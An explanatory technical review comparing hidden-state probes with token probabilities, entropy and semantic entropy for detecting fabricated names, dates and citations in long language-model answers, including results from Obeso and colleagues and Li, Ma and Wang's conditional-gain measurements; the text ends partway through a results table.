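# What hidden-state probes add beyond token probabilities and entropy

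## Token scores, hidden states and fabricated spans

Hallucination detection is the task of automatically finding parts of a language model's output that are false or unsupported by evidence, such as an invented court case, a wrong date, or a citation to a nonexistent article. Web searches can do this, but checking one sentence may take dozens of them. Signals from the model itself take less work to obtain. As it writes, the model computes a probability for every word or word fragment that could come next. A low probability, or an even spread over many candidates, may mean that a name or year is a guess. A second signal comes from a probe, a small classifier that uses the vectors the model computes on the way to those probabilities to estimate whether the text is wrong at that point.

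Researchers disagree about how much hidden-state probes add to token probabilities and entropy. The question matters in practice because the companies that run the strongest models return text and sometimes probabilities, but not the hidden states a probe needs.

### From hidden state to written token

A model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For example, a model answering a question about Marie Curie may have written "She won her second Nobel Prize in 19" and now have to produce the last two digits of the year.

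The model first turns each token of the text so far into a vector, a long list of numbers, and passes these vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention part, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and a feed-forward part, which transforms the vector at each position on its own. In the notation of *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (2026), both parts add their result to the vector and neither replaces it:

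h(layer ℓ) = h(layer ℓ − 1) + attention update + feed-forward update

A token's hidden state at a given layer is its vector after that layer, so a token has one hidden state per layer. Li, Ma and Wang tested two small open models in *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses* (2026). One of them, Qwen2.5-7B, has 28 layers, and each hidden state contains 3,584 numbers.

After the last layer, the model normalises the final hidden state and multiplies it by a matrix with one column for every token in the vocabulary. This gives each token a raw score, called a logit. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by raising e to the power of each logit and dividing each result by their sum, so that all the values are positive and add up to 1. The software then draws a token from this distribution, or takes the most probable one, appends it to the text, and repeats the computation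 for the next position.

The model computes the probability of "12" from the hidden state at the previous token, but a probe that scores "12" typically reads the hidden state at "12" itself, which the model computes only once "12" is part of the text.

### Scores from the output

Write p(t) for the probability that the model gave to the token t it went on to write. A low p(t) is the simplest warning there is. Papers often report it as perplexity:

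perplexity = exp(−log p(t)) = 1 / p(t)

A token written at probability 0.5 has a perplexity of 2, and one written at 0.1 has a perplexity of 10. Token entropy also takes in the candidates that the model passed over:

H = −Σ p(v) log p(v), summed over every token v in the vocabulary

The entropy H is in nats when the logarithm is natural. It is 0 when one token has all the probability and log k when k tokens share it equally, or 0.69 for two tokens and 1.10 for three. Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025) use these definitions for the scores they compare their probes against in *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*.

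Neither token probability nor entropy measures the risk of error directly, and both can be badly misleading. In an invented example, a model's answer about Marie Curie contains the correct sentence "She was born in Warsaw", which could just as well have opened with "Curie" or "Marie". The model later writes that she won her second Nobel Prize in 1912, when the correct year is 1911.

| Token written | Candidates and probabilities | Entropy (nats) | Perplexity |
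|---|---|---|---|
| "She" (correct) | She 0.4, Curie 0.3, Marie 0.3 | 1.09 | 2.50 |
| "12" (false) | 12 0.95, 11 0.05 | 0.20 | 1.05 |

Someone who starts with the highest-entropy token will check a harmless pronoun and skip the false year. Lowering the entropy threshold does not help, because any threshold low enough to flag the year also flags the pronoun.

Kossen, Han and colleagues (2024) explain in *Semantic Entropy Probes* that token probabilities mix uncertainty about what to say with uncertainty about how to phrase it. Goldshtein, Grunbaum and colleagues (2026) make a related point in *Gray-Box Hallucination Detection in LLMs with Token Identities* about using probabilities without looking at which tokens they belong to. A model that splits its probability between "big" and "small" can have the same entropy as one that splits it between "big" and "huge", though only the first split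 makes the sentence's meaning uncertain.

Semantic entropy is meant to measure uncertainty about meaning without counting differences in phrasing. The method samples several answers to the same question, groups those that mean the same thing, and computes the entropy over the groups. Two answers belong together when a separate model judges that each implies the other. If a model asked for the capital of France answers "Paris", "It's Paris" and "The capital of France is Paris", the answers form one group and the semantic entropy is 0. "Naples", "Rome" and "Berlin" form three groups, with an entropy of 1.10. The method takes more computation than ordinary use because it needs about five to ten generations instead of one. For a name or date inside a long answer, Obeso and colleagues cut the text just before it, sample ten continuations and group those.

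Semantic entropy removes the false alarm in the Curie example, because every version of the first sentence puts her birth in Warsaw. It does little to flag the wrong year. If "12" has a probability of 0.95, ten samples will all agree on it about 60% of the time, and the semantic entropy is then 0. A wrong answer that the model wrote at high probability or low entropy is a confident error. Scores that measure spread give little sign of such errors, because there is little spread to measure.

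### Linear probes and their labels

A probe swaps the fixed formula for one that its builders fit to examples. The standard form is linear:

p = sigmoid(w·h + b)

Here h is the hidden state of one token at one layer, and w is a list of weights of the same length. The product w·h is the sum of the two lists' entries multiplied pair by pair. The sigmoid function, 1 / (1 + e^(−x)), converts w·h + b, where b is a constant, into p, a number between 0 and 1. For Qwen2.5-7B, w and b together contain 3,585 numbers to fit. Training adjusts only these numbers, not the language model, until p is high on tokens from known errors and low on the rest. The builder also has to choose the layer. Obeso and colleagues read h at about 95% of the model's depth, and Li, Ma and Wang read it at 70%.

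This formula doesn't use token probability, so a probe could in principle give a high score to a "12" generated with probability 0.95, provided that the hidden states at false dates differ from those at true ones in some consistent direction. Only experiments can show whether they do.

The probe is deliberately linear, even though other classifiers fit better. According to *Grounding Probes* (2026), a linear probe recovers only what the hidden states already encode linearly, whereas a probe with several layers can compute the answer itself, which makes it hard to tell what the hidden states contained from what the probe worked out. The linear probe in that paper also needs only a single dot product, which takes less than half a millisecond.

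A LoRA probe changes the model as well as reading its hidden states. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) adds small extra weights to the model's layers, which are trained together with the probe's own parameters, w and b. These extra weights can reshape the hidden states so that errors are easier to separate. They can also change what the model writes, unless the training penalises such changes. A high score from a LoRA probe is therefore weaker evidence about what the original hidden states contained.

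Either kind needs labels, and labelling long text is expensive. Obeso and colleagues had models write long, detailed answers, then gave each answer to Anthropic's Claude 4 Sonnet with web search. Claude picked out people, organisations, places, dates, quantities and citations, looked for evidence, and marked each as supported, not supported or lacking sufficient information. The researchers counted the last two as hallucinated. They discarded any span they could not match to the original text, since Claude sometimes invented spans.

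They also checked the labels. A human annotator agreed with Claude on 84% of a sample of 50. They then planted 904 errors in paraphrased Wikipedia text, and the pipeline found 729 of them (80.6%) but wrongly flagged 15.8% of the unaltered facts. The labels are decent but quite noisy. The noise affects the test data as much as the training data, so even a perfect detector would score below perfect, and a probe could score higher by reproducing the labeller's recurring mistakes.

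Labels can also come from sources other than judgments of correctness, but this can change what the probe learns. Kossen and colleagues train probes to predict whether semantic entropy is high or low. This requires no knowledge of the right answers, but the probe estimates how much the model's answers vary, not whether they are wrong. Li, Ma and Wang avoided judging answers in one of their two tasks by asking models for identifiers from two public cybersecurity catalogues and counting a response as an error if it contained an identifier not in the catalogues.

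### Scoring a long answer span by span

Much of the earlier research used short trivia questions, where an answer makes one claim and is right or wrong as a whole. Long answers mix correct and incorrect claims, often within one sentence. *Can Your Uncertainty Scores Detect Hallucinated Entity?* (Yeh, Kamachee and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from a biography that ChatGPT wrote: "He was born on March 9, 1941, in Ramos Mejia." The date is right but the place is wrong, so a single label for the sentence, let alone for the biography, would hide the difference.

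Most of what follows uses the fabricated span as its unit, meaning a run of tokens that the labeller found to be unsupported. Names, dates and citations have clear first and last tokens, so a detector can score them as they appear. One alternative is to break the text into short claims and verify each. But a claim is a rewording, so it no longer lines up with the tokens that the model wrote, and a checker has to wait for the end of the sentence before extracting it. The word "fabricated" is slightly loose, because Obeso and colleagues instructed Claude to check whether an entity is correct in its context as well as whether it exists. A wrong date, such as 1912 in the Curie sentence, therefore counts as fabricated.

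This unit suits some errors better than others. The phrase "Never ratified by the U.S. Senate due to opposition from Senator Henry Jackson" names a real body and a real senator, so if it is false, the error is in how it relates them. The labelling pipeline tends to mark the whole phrase in such cases. These cases seem to be a minority, since the median span in one of the test sets has 5 tokens and nine in ten have 13 or fewer.

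A detector produces one score per token, but the evaluation requires one per span. Obeso and colleagues use the highest token score in the span, which is called the span-max rule. In their example, "born in 2002", only the final "02" may be wrong. If a probe gave the tokens "born", "in", "20" and "02" scores of 0.05, 0.05, 0.10 and 0.90, the maximum would be 0.90. The average, which Yeh and colleagues use, would be 0.275, so the error could go undetected at many thresholds.

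Taking the maximum also has a drawback, because a single stray high-scoring token is enough to flag a correct span as false. This probably hurts entropy more than it hurts a probe. A test that scores only entities skips the pronoun in the Curie example, but it still scores a correct "University of Paris" that could equally have been "the Sorbonne", and all the entropy of that choice falls on the first token. Entropy is a fixed formula, but a probe can be trained to account for the rule. Obeso and colleagues include span-max in training, so that a false span needs only one high-scoring token, while every token in a true span has to score low.

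### AUC and recall at 10% false positives

The usual summary of span scores is the AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (also written AUROC). It equals the chance that a randomly picked error gets a higher score than a randomly picked correct item. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. At 0.8, the error scores higher in four out of five such pairs. On the two tokens in the Curie table, entropy has an AUC of 0 because it is higher for the correct token than for the error.

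AUC averages over all possible thresholds, including many that nobody would use. Recall at 10% false positives uses a single threshold, set so that the detector wrongly flags one correct item in ten, and measures the share of errors it catches.

The practical meaning of such a figure depends on how common errors are. The biographies that Yeh and colleagues labelled contain about 120 units each, including ordinary words, and 15% of the units are hallucinated, which gives 18 errors and 102 correct units per biography. A detector with a recall of 50% at this threshold would catch 9 of the errors and raise about 10 false alarms. If the same biography had only 2 errors, the detector would catch one and raise 12 false alarms, although its AUC and recall would be unchanged. Li, Ma and Wang add that AUC measures only ranking, and that practical value also depends on the choice of threshold, on whether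 a score of 0.8 corresponds to an 80% risk, and on the resources needed to read out the hidden states.

### Three kinds of access

The signals a detector can use depend on what the model's operator exposes. *OpenHalDet* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark that runs 16 detectors under one protocol, uses the now common division into black-box, grey-box and white-box methods. Black-box methods use only text. They can ask the model how confident it is, or sample several answers and look for contradictions. Grey-box methods also use token probabilities. White-box methods use hidden states, attention patterns or other internal quantities, which in practice requires the model's weights or the cooperation of someone who has them.

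The boundaries between access categories are not quite fixed. *Mycelium* (2026), a meta-study of detectors, classes uncertainty scores from the generating model as white-box. *OpenHalDet* classes semantic entropy as grey-box, but the variant that Kossen and colleagues use needs only text, because it estimates the probability of each meaning by counting samples. Grey-box access also varies in how much it includes. An interface typically returns the few most probable tokens at each position, with their probabilities. Goldshtein and colleagues point out that most detectors have ignored which tokens these are.

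Token log-probabilities are becoming harder to get from the leading commercial models. *Using GPT-6*, OpenAI's guide for developers, requires requests to leave out log-probabilities when reasoning is on. Users can't turn reasoning off in GPT-6 Astra or GPT-6.1 Sol, but they can in the cheaper GPT-6.1 Terra and GPT-6 Luna. In *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models (3.1 Pro, 3.6 Flash)*, a thread on Google's developer forum, someone replying to J_Kvt wrote that the 3.X models no longer return log-probabilities and that this is intended. Outside users of models that don't return log-probabilities have only the text and as many repeated samples as their budget allows.

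Li, Ma and Wang use the term output-side information for everything available to a detector without hidden states: the prompt, the text, the token probabilities where available, and repeated samples. The dispute is over what hidden states add to this information. Obeso and colleagues argue that probes find fabricated spans in long answers far better than token probabilities, entropy or semantic entropy do, and require little enough computation to run while the model is still generating the answer. According to Li, Ma and Wang, a probe can do very well on its own and still add little to a detector that already makes full use of output-side information.

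## The case for a large gain: direct comparisons on long answers

The best evidence for hidden-state probes comes from tests that score the same names, dates and citations with both a probe and token probabilities. Obeso and colleagues ran such a test on thousands of long answers. Their linear probe found about twice as many fabricated entities as entropy did at the same false-alarm rate, and did so without web searches or repeated samples.

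### Prompts that draw out fabrications

The prompts come from LongFact, an existing set of 2,280 requests for factual information, and LongFact++, an extension ten times as large. Obeso and colleagues wrote the extension because the original prompts often drew vague, generic answers. Most of the new prompts cover narrow topics, such as how herpesviruses copy their DNA. Claude Sonnet proposed 1,000 of these topics, and a model then wrote 20 questions on each. The other prompts ask for biographies (500 prompts), research summaries with references (about 1,000) and the background of landmark American court cases (500). The researchers also tried less famous cases, but the models mostly refused to answer.

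Every prompt ended with a request for as many names, numbers, dates and places as possible, so the answers are denser in checkable details than ordinary chatbot answers, and probably in errors. That makes them good training data, but the share of fabricated entities in them is a poor guide to everyday use. Goodfire, an interpretability company, also used LongFact++ prompts, training its own probes on answers from Google's Gemma that were labeled using Gemini 2.5 and web search.

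For testing, Obeso and colleagues set aside 1,000 prompts from each set and kept them out of training for every model.

### What the probes and the baselines had to work with

Most of the results concern two models, Llama-3.1-8B and Llama-3.3-70B. The training data included 8,000 long answers and one or two thousand short answers to trivia questions from each. It also included 2,000 long answers from each of three other models, for a total of about 25,000 labelled answers. Entropy involved no training, so a detector trained on output probabilities would have been a closer comparison for the probe.

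The training penalty has two parts. The first looks at each token separately and uses binary cross-entropy, which is −log p for a token in a fabricated span and −log(1 − p) for any other token, where p is the probe's score. Giving a fabricated token a score of 0.9 costs 0.11, and giving it 0.1 costs 2.30. The second part applies the same formula once per span, to the highest score in the span:

loss = (1 − ω) × token penalties + ω × span penalties

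The weight ω rises from 0 to 1 during training. At the start, every token contributes, which keeps learning stable. By the end, only the highest score in each span matters. Tokens inside labelled spans also count ten times as much as the rest, because ordinary words would otherwise outweigh them.

At test time, perplexity and entropy were also scored by their maximum over each span. This is more favorable to entropy than averaging would be, because uncertainty about a name tends to show up on one token.

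Semantic entropy took far more computation than a linear probe. The ten continuations for each entity make 45 pairs, and GPT-4.1 had to judge whether the two continuations in each pair implied each other. An answer with 100 entities would need 1,000 continuations and 4,500 comparisons, whereas a linear probe needs one dot product per token.

### The results

The AUCs for the two Llama models follow. HealthBench is a set of medical questions that the researchers used only for testing, TriviaQA has short trivia questions, and MATH has mathematics problems.

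| Model and test set | Perplexity | Entropy | Semantic entropy | Linear probe | LoRA probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70B, LongFact | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| 70B, HealthBench | 0.64 | 0.65 | 0.60 | 0.87 | 0.91 |
| 70B, TriviaQA | 0.81 | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.95 | 0.98 |
| 70B, MATH | 0.78 | 0.69 | 0.79 | 0.86 | 0.88 |
| 8B, LongFact | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.72 | 0.85 | 0.89 |
| 8B, HealthBench | 0.65 | 0.67 | 0.65 | 0.86 | 0.90 |
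| 8B, TriviaQA | 0.90 | 0.94 | 0.91 | 0.92 | 0.97 |
| 8B, MATH | 0.71 | 0.78 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.88 |

On long answers, the probes do better in every comparison by a wide margin. For the 70B model on the LongFact++ test prompts, entropy scores 0.74, the linear probe 0.89 and the LoRA probe 0.93. The difference is most striking on HealthBench, where entropy scores 0.07 lower than on LongFact for the same model, while the linear probe scores no lower. However, LongFact++ already contains medical topics and the same pipeline labelled both sets, so HealthBench tests a new style of prompt more than a new subject.

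Suppose an answer contains 100 entities, 20 of them fabricated, and a reader will accept false alarms on 8 of the 80 correct ones (10%). At the 70B model's recall on LongFact, entropy finds about 6 of the 20 fabrications, semantic entropy 8, the linear probe 13 and the LoRA probe 14. A reader who looks up everything the linear probe flags will check 21 entities and find 13 errors, compared with 14 entities and 6 errors using entropy.

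The weights added for the LoRA probes in the table also changed what the model wrote, and its answers got worse. GPT-4.1 preferred the modified 8B model's answers to the original's only 34% of the time, and the model's score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, fell from 70.9% to 67.4%. A stronger penalty on changes to the next-token probabilities fixed both problems. The win rate rose to 53% and the MMLU score to 71.2%, while the AUC on LongFact fell only from 0.894 to 0.890.

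Obeso and colleagues repeated the probe training on Gemma-2-9B, Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-Small-24B, with only 2,000 answers each. Linear probes reached 0.82 to 0.85 on LongFact, and LoRA probes reached 0.87 to 0.89. They report no entropy scores for these models, so the estimate of the gap between probes and entropy comes from two models in one family.

Obeso and colleagues also tried using the probe to stop the model mid-answer. On SimpleQA, a set of hard factual questions, Llama-3.3-70B attempted about 76 questions in 100 and got 21 right and 55 wrong. When the system abstained as soon as the probe scored any token above 0.5, it attempted 19 and got about 10 right and 9 wrong. This removed most of the errors but also more than half of the correct answers. They conclude that the probes are not reliable enough for production.

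### How much the labels could distort the gap

All of these figures measure agreement with Claude's labels. In the audit on altered Wikipedia text, Claude missed some errors and, more worryingly for these comparisons, wrongly flagged 15.8% of the unaltered facts.

Claude picked out 729 of the 904 planted errors as entities to check, and labelled all 729 correctly. It missed the other 175 because it never picked them out. The test scores only the entities that Claude picked out, so it excludes such errors. If they tend to be the subtler ones, the test is easier than real text for both entropy and probes.

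Correct entities that Claude wrongly flags stay in the test and count as fabrications. In the example of 100 entities with 20 truly fabricated, Claude would flag those 20 and, at the audited rate, about 13 of the 80 correct ones. A detector that separated true from false perfectly, but couldn't predict which correct entities Claude would flag, would rank 20 of the 33 flagged entities above everything else and do no better than chance on the other 13. Its AUC would be about 0.80. The real probes scored 0.87 and 0.90.

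This could happen in a few ways. Fabrications may be much more common than one in five, which is possible with prompts like these. The ceiling reaches 0.90 when nearly 40 of the 100 are fabricated. Claude may also make fewer wrong flags on ordinary answers than on the audit text, although Obeso and colleagues suspect that Wikipedia material is easier to verify. Or the probes may have partly learned to predict which true facts Claude fails to confirm.

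The probe may plausibly have learned Claude's labeling habits, because a real but obscure conference paper counts as fabricated if Claude couldn't find it. A probe trained on thousands of such cases can learn to give obscure citations a high score, which will improve its test results. Entropy may also be higher on obscure names, but nobody fitted it to Claude's labels. Scoring only the entities that Claude marked "not supported" would help to show whether the probe is detecting fabrication or predicting Claude's labels.

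Label noise favours the probe only if the mistakes have a pattern that training can pick up. Random mistakes pull every detector's AUC towards 0.5, which shrinks the gap between a good detector and a weak one. When Claude Opus 4 relabelled 224 of the 8B model's answers, the AUCs of two probes rose by about 0.01, so the results don't depend on one version of Claude. But Opus 4 comes from the same company and may miss the same obscure sources. The human check was independent but covered only 50 entities. None of this comes close to explaining a gap of 0.16 to 0.22 for the 70B model, but it leaves the gap's true size uncertain.

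### Why entropy does worse in long answers

For the 70B model, the linear probe's AUC is higher than entropy's by 0.11 on TriviaQA, 0.16 on LongFact and 0.22 on HealthBench. The gap widens because entropy's AUC falls more than the probe's, which drops by less than 0.1.

A likely reason is that a trivia question fixes what the answer must be about, while a long answer leaves the model free to choose which fact to give. Consider a biography of Marie Curie that has reached the words "She worked with". The next name could be Pierre Curie, Gustave Bémont or André-Louis Debierne, and all three would be correct. Entropy is high here even though the model is in no danger of making an error. Semantic entropy is designed to ignore differences in wording, but the three names differ in meaning, so it is high too. This may be why it does no better than plain entropy on LongFact.

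The signal also fades after the first token of a hallucination. Snel and Oh (2025), in *First Hallucination Tokens Are Different from Conditional Ones*, recomputed the token probabilities of three Llama-2 models and Mistral-7B on answers from RAGTruth, a collection in which annotators marked the hallucinated passages. Entropy had an AUC close to 0.8 on the first token of a hallucinated span, but barely above 0.5 on later tokens. Once a model has written an invented first name, a surname is easy to predict, so the probabilities look normal again. *Temporal Multi-Signal Fusion for Token-Level Hallucination Detection* (2026) likewise reports that average entropy rose from 1.18 to 1.66 at the start of a hallucination, across 1,136 spans.

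Span-max keeps that first spike, so the fading signal can't by itself explain the weak baselines on LongFact. Snel and Oh compared hallucinated tokens with all other tokens, including easily predicted words like "of" and "the". But Obeso and colleagues compared fabricated entities with correct ones, which also start with a spike because the model had a choice at that point. This difference in comparison probably explains some of the gap between 0.8 and entropy's 0.71 to 0.74 on LongFact.

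Performance drops similarly on long answers when the model itself is asked to identify hallucinations. Obeso and colleagues quoted a sentence from the model's own answer back to it and asked whether it contained a hallucination. AUCs were 0.81 to 0.89 on TriviaQA but only 0.58 to 0.68 on long answers. Fine-tuning the models to answer this question barely helped, which suggests that labelled data alone doesn't produce a good detector. Obeso and colleagues concede that a better prompt, or training on written-out reasoning, might have helped more. The 70B model was clearly better at the task than the 8B model, so stronger models may do better.

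### Short answers and mathematics

The linear probe's lead is much less dependable on short answers. For Llama-3.1-8B on TriviaQA, entropy has an AUC of 0.938 and the linear probe 0.918. At a 10% false positive rate, entropy catches 86% of the wrong answers and the probe 76%. Semantic entropy also has a slightly higher AUC than the linear probe on MATH for the 8B model, 0.852 to 0.845. The LoRA probe has the highest AUC in every row of the table.

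The way the researchers built the TriviaQA test probably helps every method. They sampled five answers to each question and kept only the questions that the model got all right or all wrong. This removes questions where the model switches between a right and a wrong answer, for which entropy is high whichever one it writes. The remaining questions that it gets right are mostly ones it answers with confidence.

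The probes may have had an extra advantage on TriviaQA. The training pool mixed answers from both Llama models, and a question in one model's test set could appear in the other's training set. A probe could therefore have been trained on a test question paired with the other model's answer. The long-form results don't have this problem, because the shared test prompts were excluded from every model's training data.

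Other short-answer results are also mixed. *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs (2026)* compares semantic entropy with two kinds of probe on several models. On TriviaQA, semantic entropy scores 0.88 against the better probe's 0.81 for one model, but 0.84 against 0.89 for another. On BioASQ, a set of biomedical questions, the two methods' scores are mostly within a few hundredths of each other.

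Linear probes trained on trivia also transfer poorly to long answers. Obeso and colleagues trained probes for the 8B model on short answers only and tested them on LongFact. These probes scored about 0.10 lower than probes trained on long answers, regardless of the number of training examples. That would reduce the 8B model's 0.85 to about 0.75, roughly what perplexity achieves with no training. Probes trained on long answers lost less than 0.05 when tested on short ones. So for this model, most of the linear probe's lead over perplexity on long text depends on training with long answers, which are expensive to label, and not just on access to the hidden states.

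### Against methods that sample many answers

Semantic entropy was the only sampling method in these comparisons, and it is awkward to adapt to the middle of a long answer. *Simple Factuality Probes Detect Hallucinations in Long-Form Natural Language Generation* (Han, Band and colleagues, 2025) compared probes with a wider range of sampling methods, using short claims instead of entities. GPT-4o-mini split each answer into self-contained statements such as "George Washington was the first president of the United States." The researchers then fed each statement back into the language model and trained a probe on the hidden state at the statement's last token. For Llama-3.1-8B, probes on the last token reached a validation AUC of 0.80, compared with 0.55 for probes on the first token.

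They trained on answers about a range of LongFact topics and tested on biographies, so the probes had to cope with a change of subject. AUCs rose slowly with model size, from 0.73 for a 3B Llama model to 0.76 for the 405B one. The probes did better than three alternatives:

- semantic entropy, which they computed from repeated answers to questions about each claim
- P(True), where the model judges a claim after seeing alternative answers that it generated itself
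- SelfCheckGPT, which in their version asks the model to check each claim against its earlier text

The probes matched but did not beat two graph-based methods, which sample several complete answers and give more credit to claims that recur across them. The probes' advantage is that they need only one pass through the model per claim, which for the 405B model took about a hundredth of the computation of a graph method with ten samples.

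Han and colleagues therefore make a good case that probes can replace compute-intensive sampling. Their experiment is much weaker evidence about what probes add to token probabilities, because it has no token-probability baseline. Their probes also read a cleaned-up restatement of each claim, so the hidden states are not the ones the model computed while writing the answer. Because semantic entropy takes so much compute, they evaluated it on a random fifth of the test claims, which makes that comparison noisier than the others.

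### Token probabilities on biographies

Token probabilities did even worse on HalluEntity, a dataset of biographies that Yeh and colleagues labelled. With Llama3-8B computing the scores, negative log-probability and entropy both had an AUC of 0.57, not far above guessing. Across the 17 open models they tried, using a larger model or a different model family made little difference.

Entropy's main problem was that it flagged too many units. Yeh and colleagues gave each score the threshold that best balanced precision, the share of flags that are right, against recall, the share of hallucinated units that are flagged. At its threshold, entropy caught 86% of the hallucinated units, but only 17% of its flags were right, in a dataset where 15% of all units are hallucinated. In a typical biography with 120 units, 18 of them hallucinated, that means flagging about 91 units to catch 15 or 16, which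 saves a reader little checking.

Errors also tended to occur where the models were more confident. Yeh and colleagues found that 9% of the first six words of a sentence were hallucinated, compared with 36% of the last six. Log-probability scores, however, raised more false alarms early in the sentence and missed more errors late. This fits the way biographies are written, since their sentences often open with something general and end with a specific detail such as the club, the city or the year.

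HalluEntity is evidence that the baseline is weak, but it doesn't show that probes do better, because Yeh and colleagues tested none. It also probably makes the baseline look weaker than it is. ChatGPT wrote the biographies, but the scores came from open models, so they measure how improbable the text was under another model, not ChatGPT's own uncertainty. Yeh and colleagues also averaged the scores over each unit, which dilutes a spike on the first token.

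The best method they tested, Focus, reached an AUC of 0.78 with no training on hallucination labels. It starts from the same log-probabilities and entropies, but ignores words that are unlikely to carry facts, adjusts for how rare each word is, and passes some uncertainty from earlier tokens to the later ones that attend to them. Skipping function words helps a lot in a dataset that counts "he" and "on" as units. Focus also needs attention weights, which most commercial interfaces don't provide. *Enoki (2026)* reported AUCs of 0.59 to 0.80 on HalluEntity for detectors that work from the text, including 0.78 for GPT-5.2 with a suitable prompt. Entropy's AUC of 0.57 is easy to beat, and beating it would not show that a detector needs hidden states.

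### A baseline below chance

One comparison shows a much larger gap than any of these but is best left out of the count. Liang and Wang (2025), in *Neural Probe-Based Hallucination Detection for Large Language Models*, trained probes for Qwen2.5-7B on the same kind of annotated LongFact answers. Their linear probe had an AUC of 0.90, against 0.46 for perplexity and 0.51 for entropy. On TriviaQA, however, their perplexity and entropy baselines scored 0.30 and 0.31, whereas Obeso and colleagues got 0.90 and 0.94 with Llama-3.1-8B.

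An AUC of 0.30 means that correct items usually had higher perplexity than errors. That would be surprising if true, because low perplexity would then indicate an error. A reversed sign is a more likely explanation, at least for TriviaQA, where flipping it would give an AUC of 0.70. But it can't fully explain the low AUCs, because the same correction on LongFact only raises the AUC from 0.46 to 0.54.

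The other difference is that Liang and Wang scored individual tokens instead of taking the maximum over each span. Most tokens in a fabricated span come after the first, and Snel and Oh found entropy almost useless on those later tokens, so a token-level AUC near 0.5 on LongFact is roughly what we would expect. That score reflects the scoring rule more than any lack of information in the probabilities.

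The probe results are also suspect, because the reported AUC and accuracy are identical to four decimal places for all eight combinations of probe and dataset. The two metrics measure different things, so one column is almost certainly a copy of the other. If both columns show accuracy, the probes' AUCs are unknown, and a high accuracy would be unimpressive in text where most tokens are correct.

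## The case for a small gain: adding hidden states to everything the output offers

The comparisons so far are between a probe trained on thousands of labelled examples and entropy, which is a fixed formula. Li, Ma and Wang used a much stronger baseline, a detector trained on several kinds of output-side information at once. They then added the hidden states and measured how much the AUC rose. It rose by at most about 0.004 when two models recalled security identifiers, and by 0.03 to 0.06 when they answered multiple-choice questions.

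### Conditional gain

They call this rise the conditional gain:

conditional gain = AUC(S* + H) − AUC(S*)

Here S* is the detector trained on output-side information, and S* + H is the same detector with hidden states added.

The gain depends on how much the two sources overlap as well as on how good each one is. Suppose an answer contains 20 fabricated names, of which an output-side detector finds 12 and a probe finds 13. Adding the probe finds only one more fabrication if its 13 include the same 12, but 8 more if they include the 8 that the other detector missed.

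The idea comes from research on grammar. *Conditional probing* (Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues, 2021) studies what hidden states reveal about a word's part of speech. The word alone is usually enough to identify it. A representation that encoded only the exceptions, such as "run" used as a noun, would therefore score worse than the word, even though it held exactly the information the word lacks. To measure that added information, the paper trains one classifier on the word and another on the word plus the hidden states, then subtracts the first score from the second. In the language model RoBERTa, scoring the hidden states on their own suggested that part-of-speech information fades in the later layers, but the subtraction showed that only the part already available from the word fades.

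With enough training data, the conditional gain should be at least as large as the probe's lead over the baseline in a head-to-head comparison, because a classifier that receives both the baseline and the hidden states can match the probe by learning to ignore the baseline. If the baseline were entropy alone, the 0.16 lead that Obeso and colleagues reported for the 70B probe on LongFact would imply a gain of at least 0.16. The case for a small gain therefore depends on a much better baseline than entropy.

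### Two tasks with errors that are easy to label

Li, Ma and Wang tested Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B on cybersecurity questions. In the recall task, the model reads the name and description of an attack technique or a software weakness and must give its identifier. A response counts as an error if it contains an identifier that is in neither MITRE ATT&CK nor the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), ignoring any copied from the prompt. Qwen made this error in 693 of 8,664 responses (8%) and Llama in 339 of 8,810 (4%).

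The label counts only invented identifiers as errors. If a model gives CWE-79, the identifier for cross-site scripting, when the correct answer is CWE-89, the identifier for SQL injection, the answer is wrong but isn't counted as an error because CWE-79 exists.

The multiple-choice questions come from CyberMetric, a set of security questions with four options each. Each model answered about 1,750 of them and got 18 or 19% wrong. For multiple choice, the probe's input is the hidden state at the answer letter. For recall, it is the average hidden state over all identifier tokens in the response.

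### The output-side detector

The baseline draws on five blocks of information:

| Block | Recall | Multiple choice |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | The identifiers in the response | The chosen letter |
| Form | Length, layout, number and position of identifiers | Option lengths and shared words |
| Text | The full response | The text of the chosen option |
| Probabilities and samples | Log-probabilities, entropy, token ranks, agreement across samples, stated confidence | Margins and entropy over the four letters, agreement across samples |
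| Prompt | The prompt and type of task | The question and all the options |

The text features are counts of words, two-word phrases and short runs of characters, with rarer ones given more weight. They capture which words appear but not what a sentence means, so the baseline is broad but not especially sophisticated.

The researchers combine the blocks by stacking. They first fit a separate logistic regression to each block, which gives five scores for every response. Another logistic regression then learns how much weight to give each score:

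S* = a + b₁s₁ + b₂s₂ + b₃s₃ + b₄s₄ + b₅s₅

S* + H adds one term to S*, the score of a probe trained on the hidden states, and refits the weights. The five output-side scores stay the same, so any change in AUC comes from the hidden-state score and the new weights.

The researchers fit the weights to the block classifiers' scores on responses that were not used to train those classifiers. A classifier with tens of thousands of word features can almost memorise its training data, so its scores on that data would make it look far more reliable than it is, and the weights would be wrong.

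Stacking keeps the 3,584 numbers in a hidden state from swamping the 14 probability and sampling features. But it may understate the gain, because the probe is trained to detect errors in general rather than the errors the other blocks miss, and the final classifier receives only the probe's overall score. Hewitt and colleagues instead put both inputs into one classifier, which can learn to use whatever information the baseline lacks.

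Each prompt in the recall task has six responses. The researchers keep all six on the same side of the split between training and test data, so that a classifier can't recognise a prompt it has trained on. They rotate through five such splits and repeat the process three times.

They estimate the uncertainty with a bootstrap. They draw prompts at random with replacement until they have as many as in the original data, take all the responses to each, and recompute the gain. They repeat this 20,000 times, and the middle 95% of the results form the interval. The classifiers stay fixed, so the intervals reflect variation from the choice of test prompts but not from training.

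### The gains on both tasks

| Model and task | Output side | Hidden states alone | Both | Gain (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, recall | 0.9889 | 0.9438 | 0.9905 | 0.0016 (0.0006 to 0.0028) |
| Llama, recall | 0.9712 | 0.9148 | 0.9752 | 0.0040 (0.0014 to 0.0075) |
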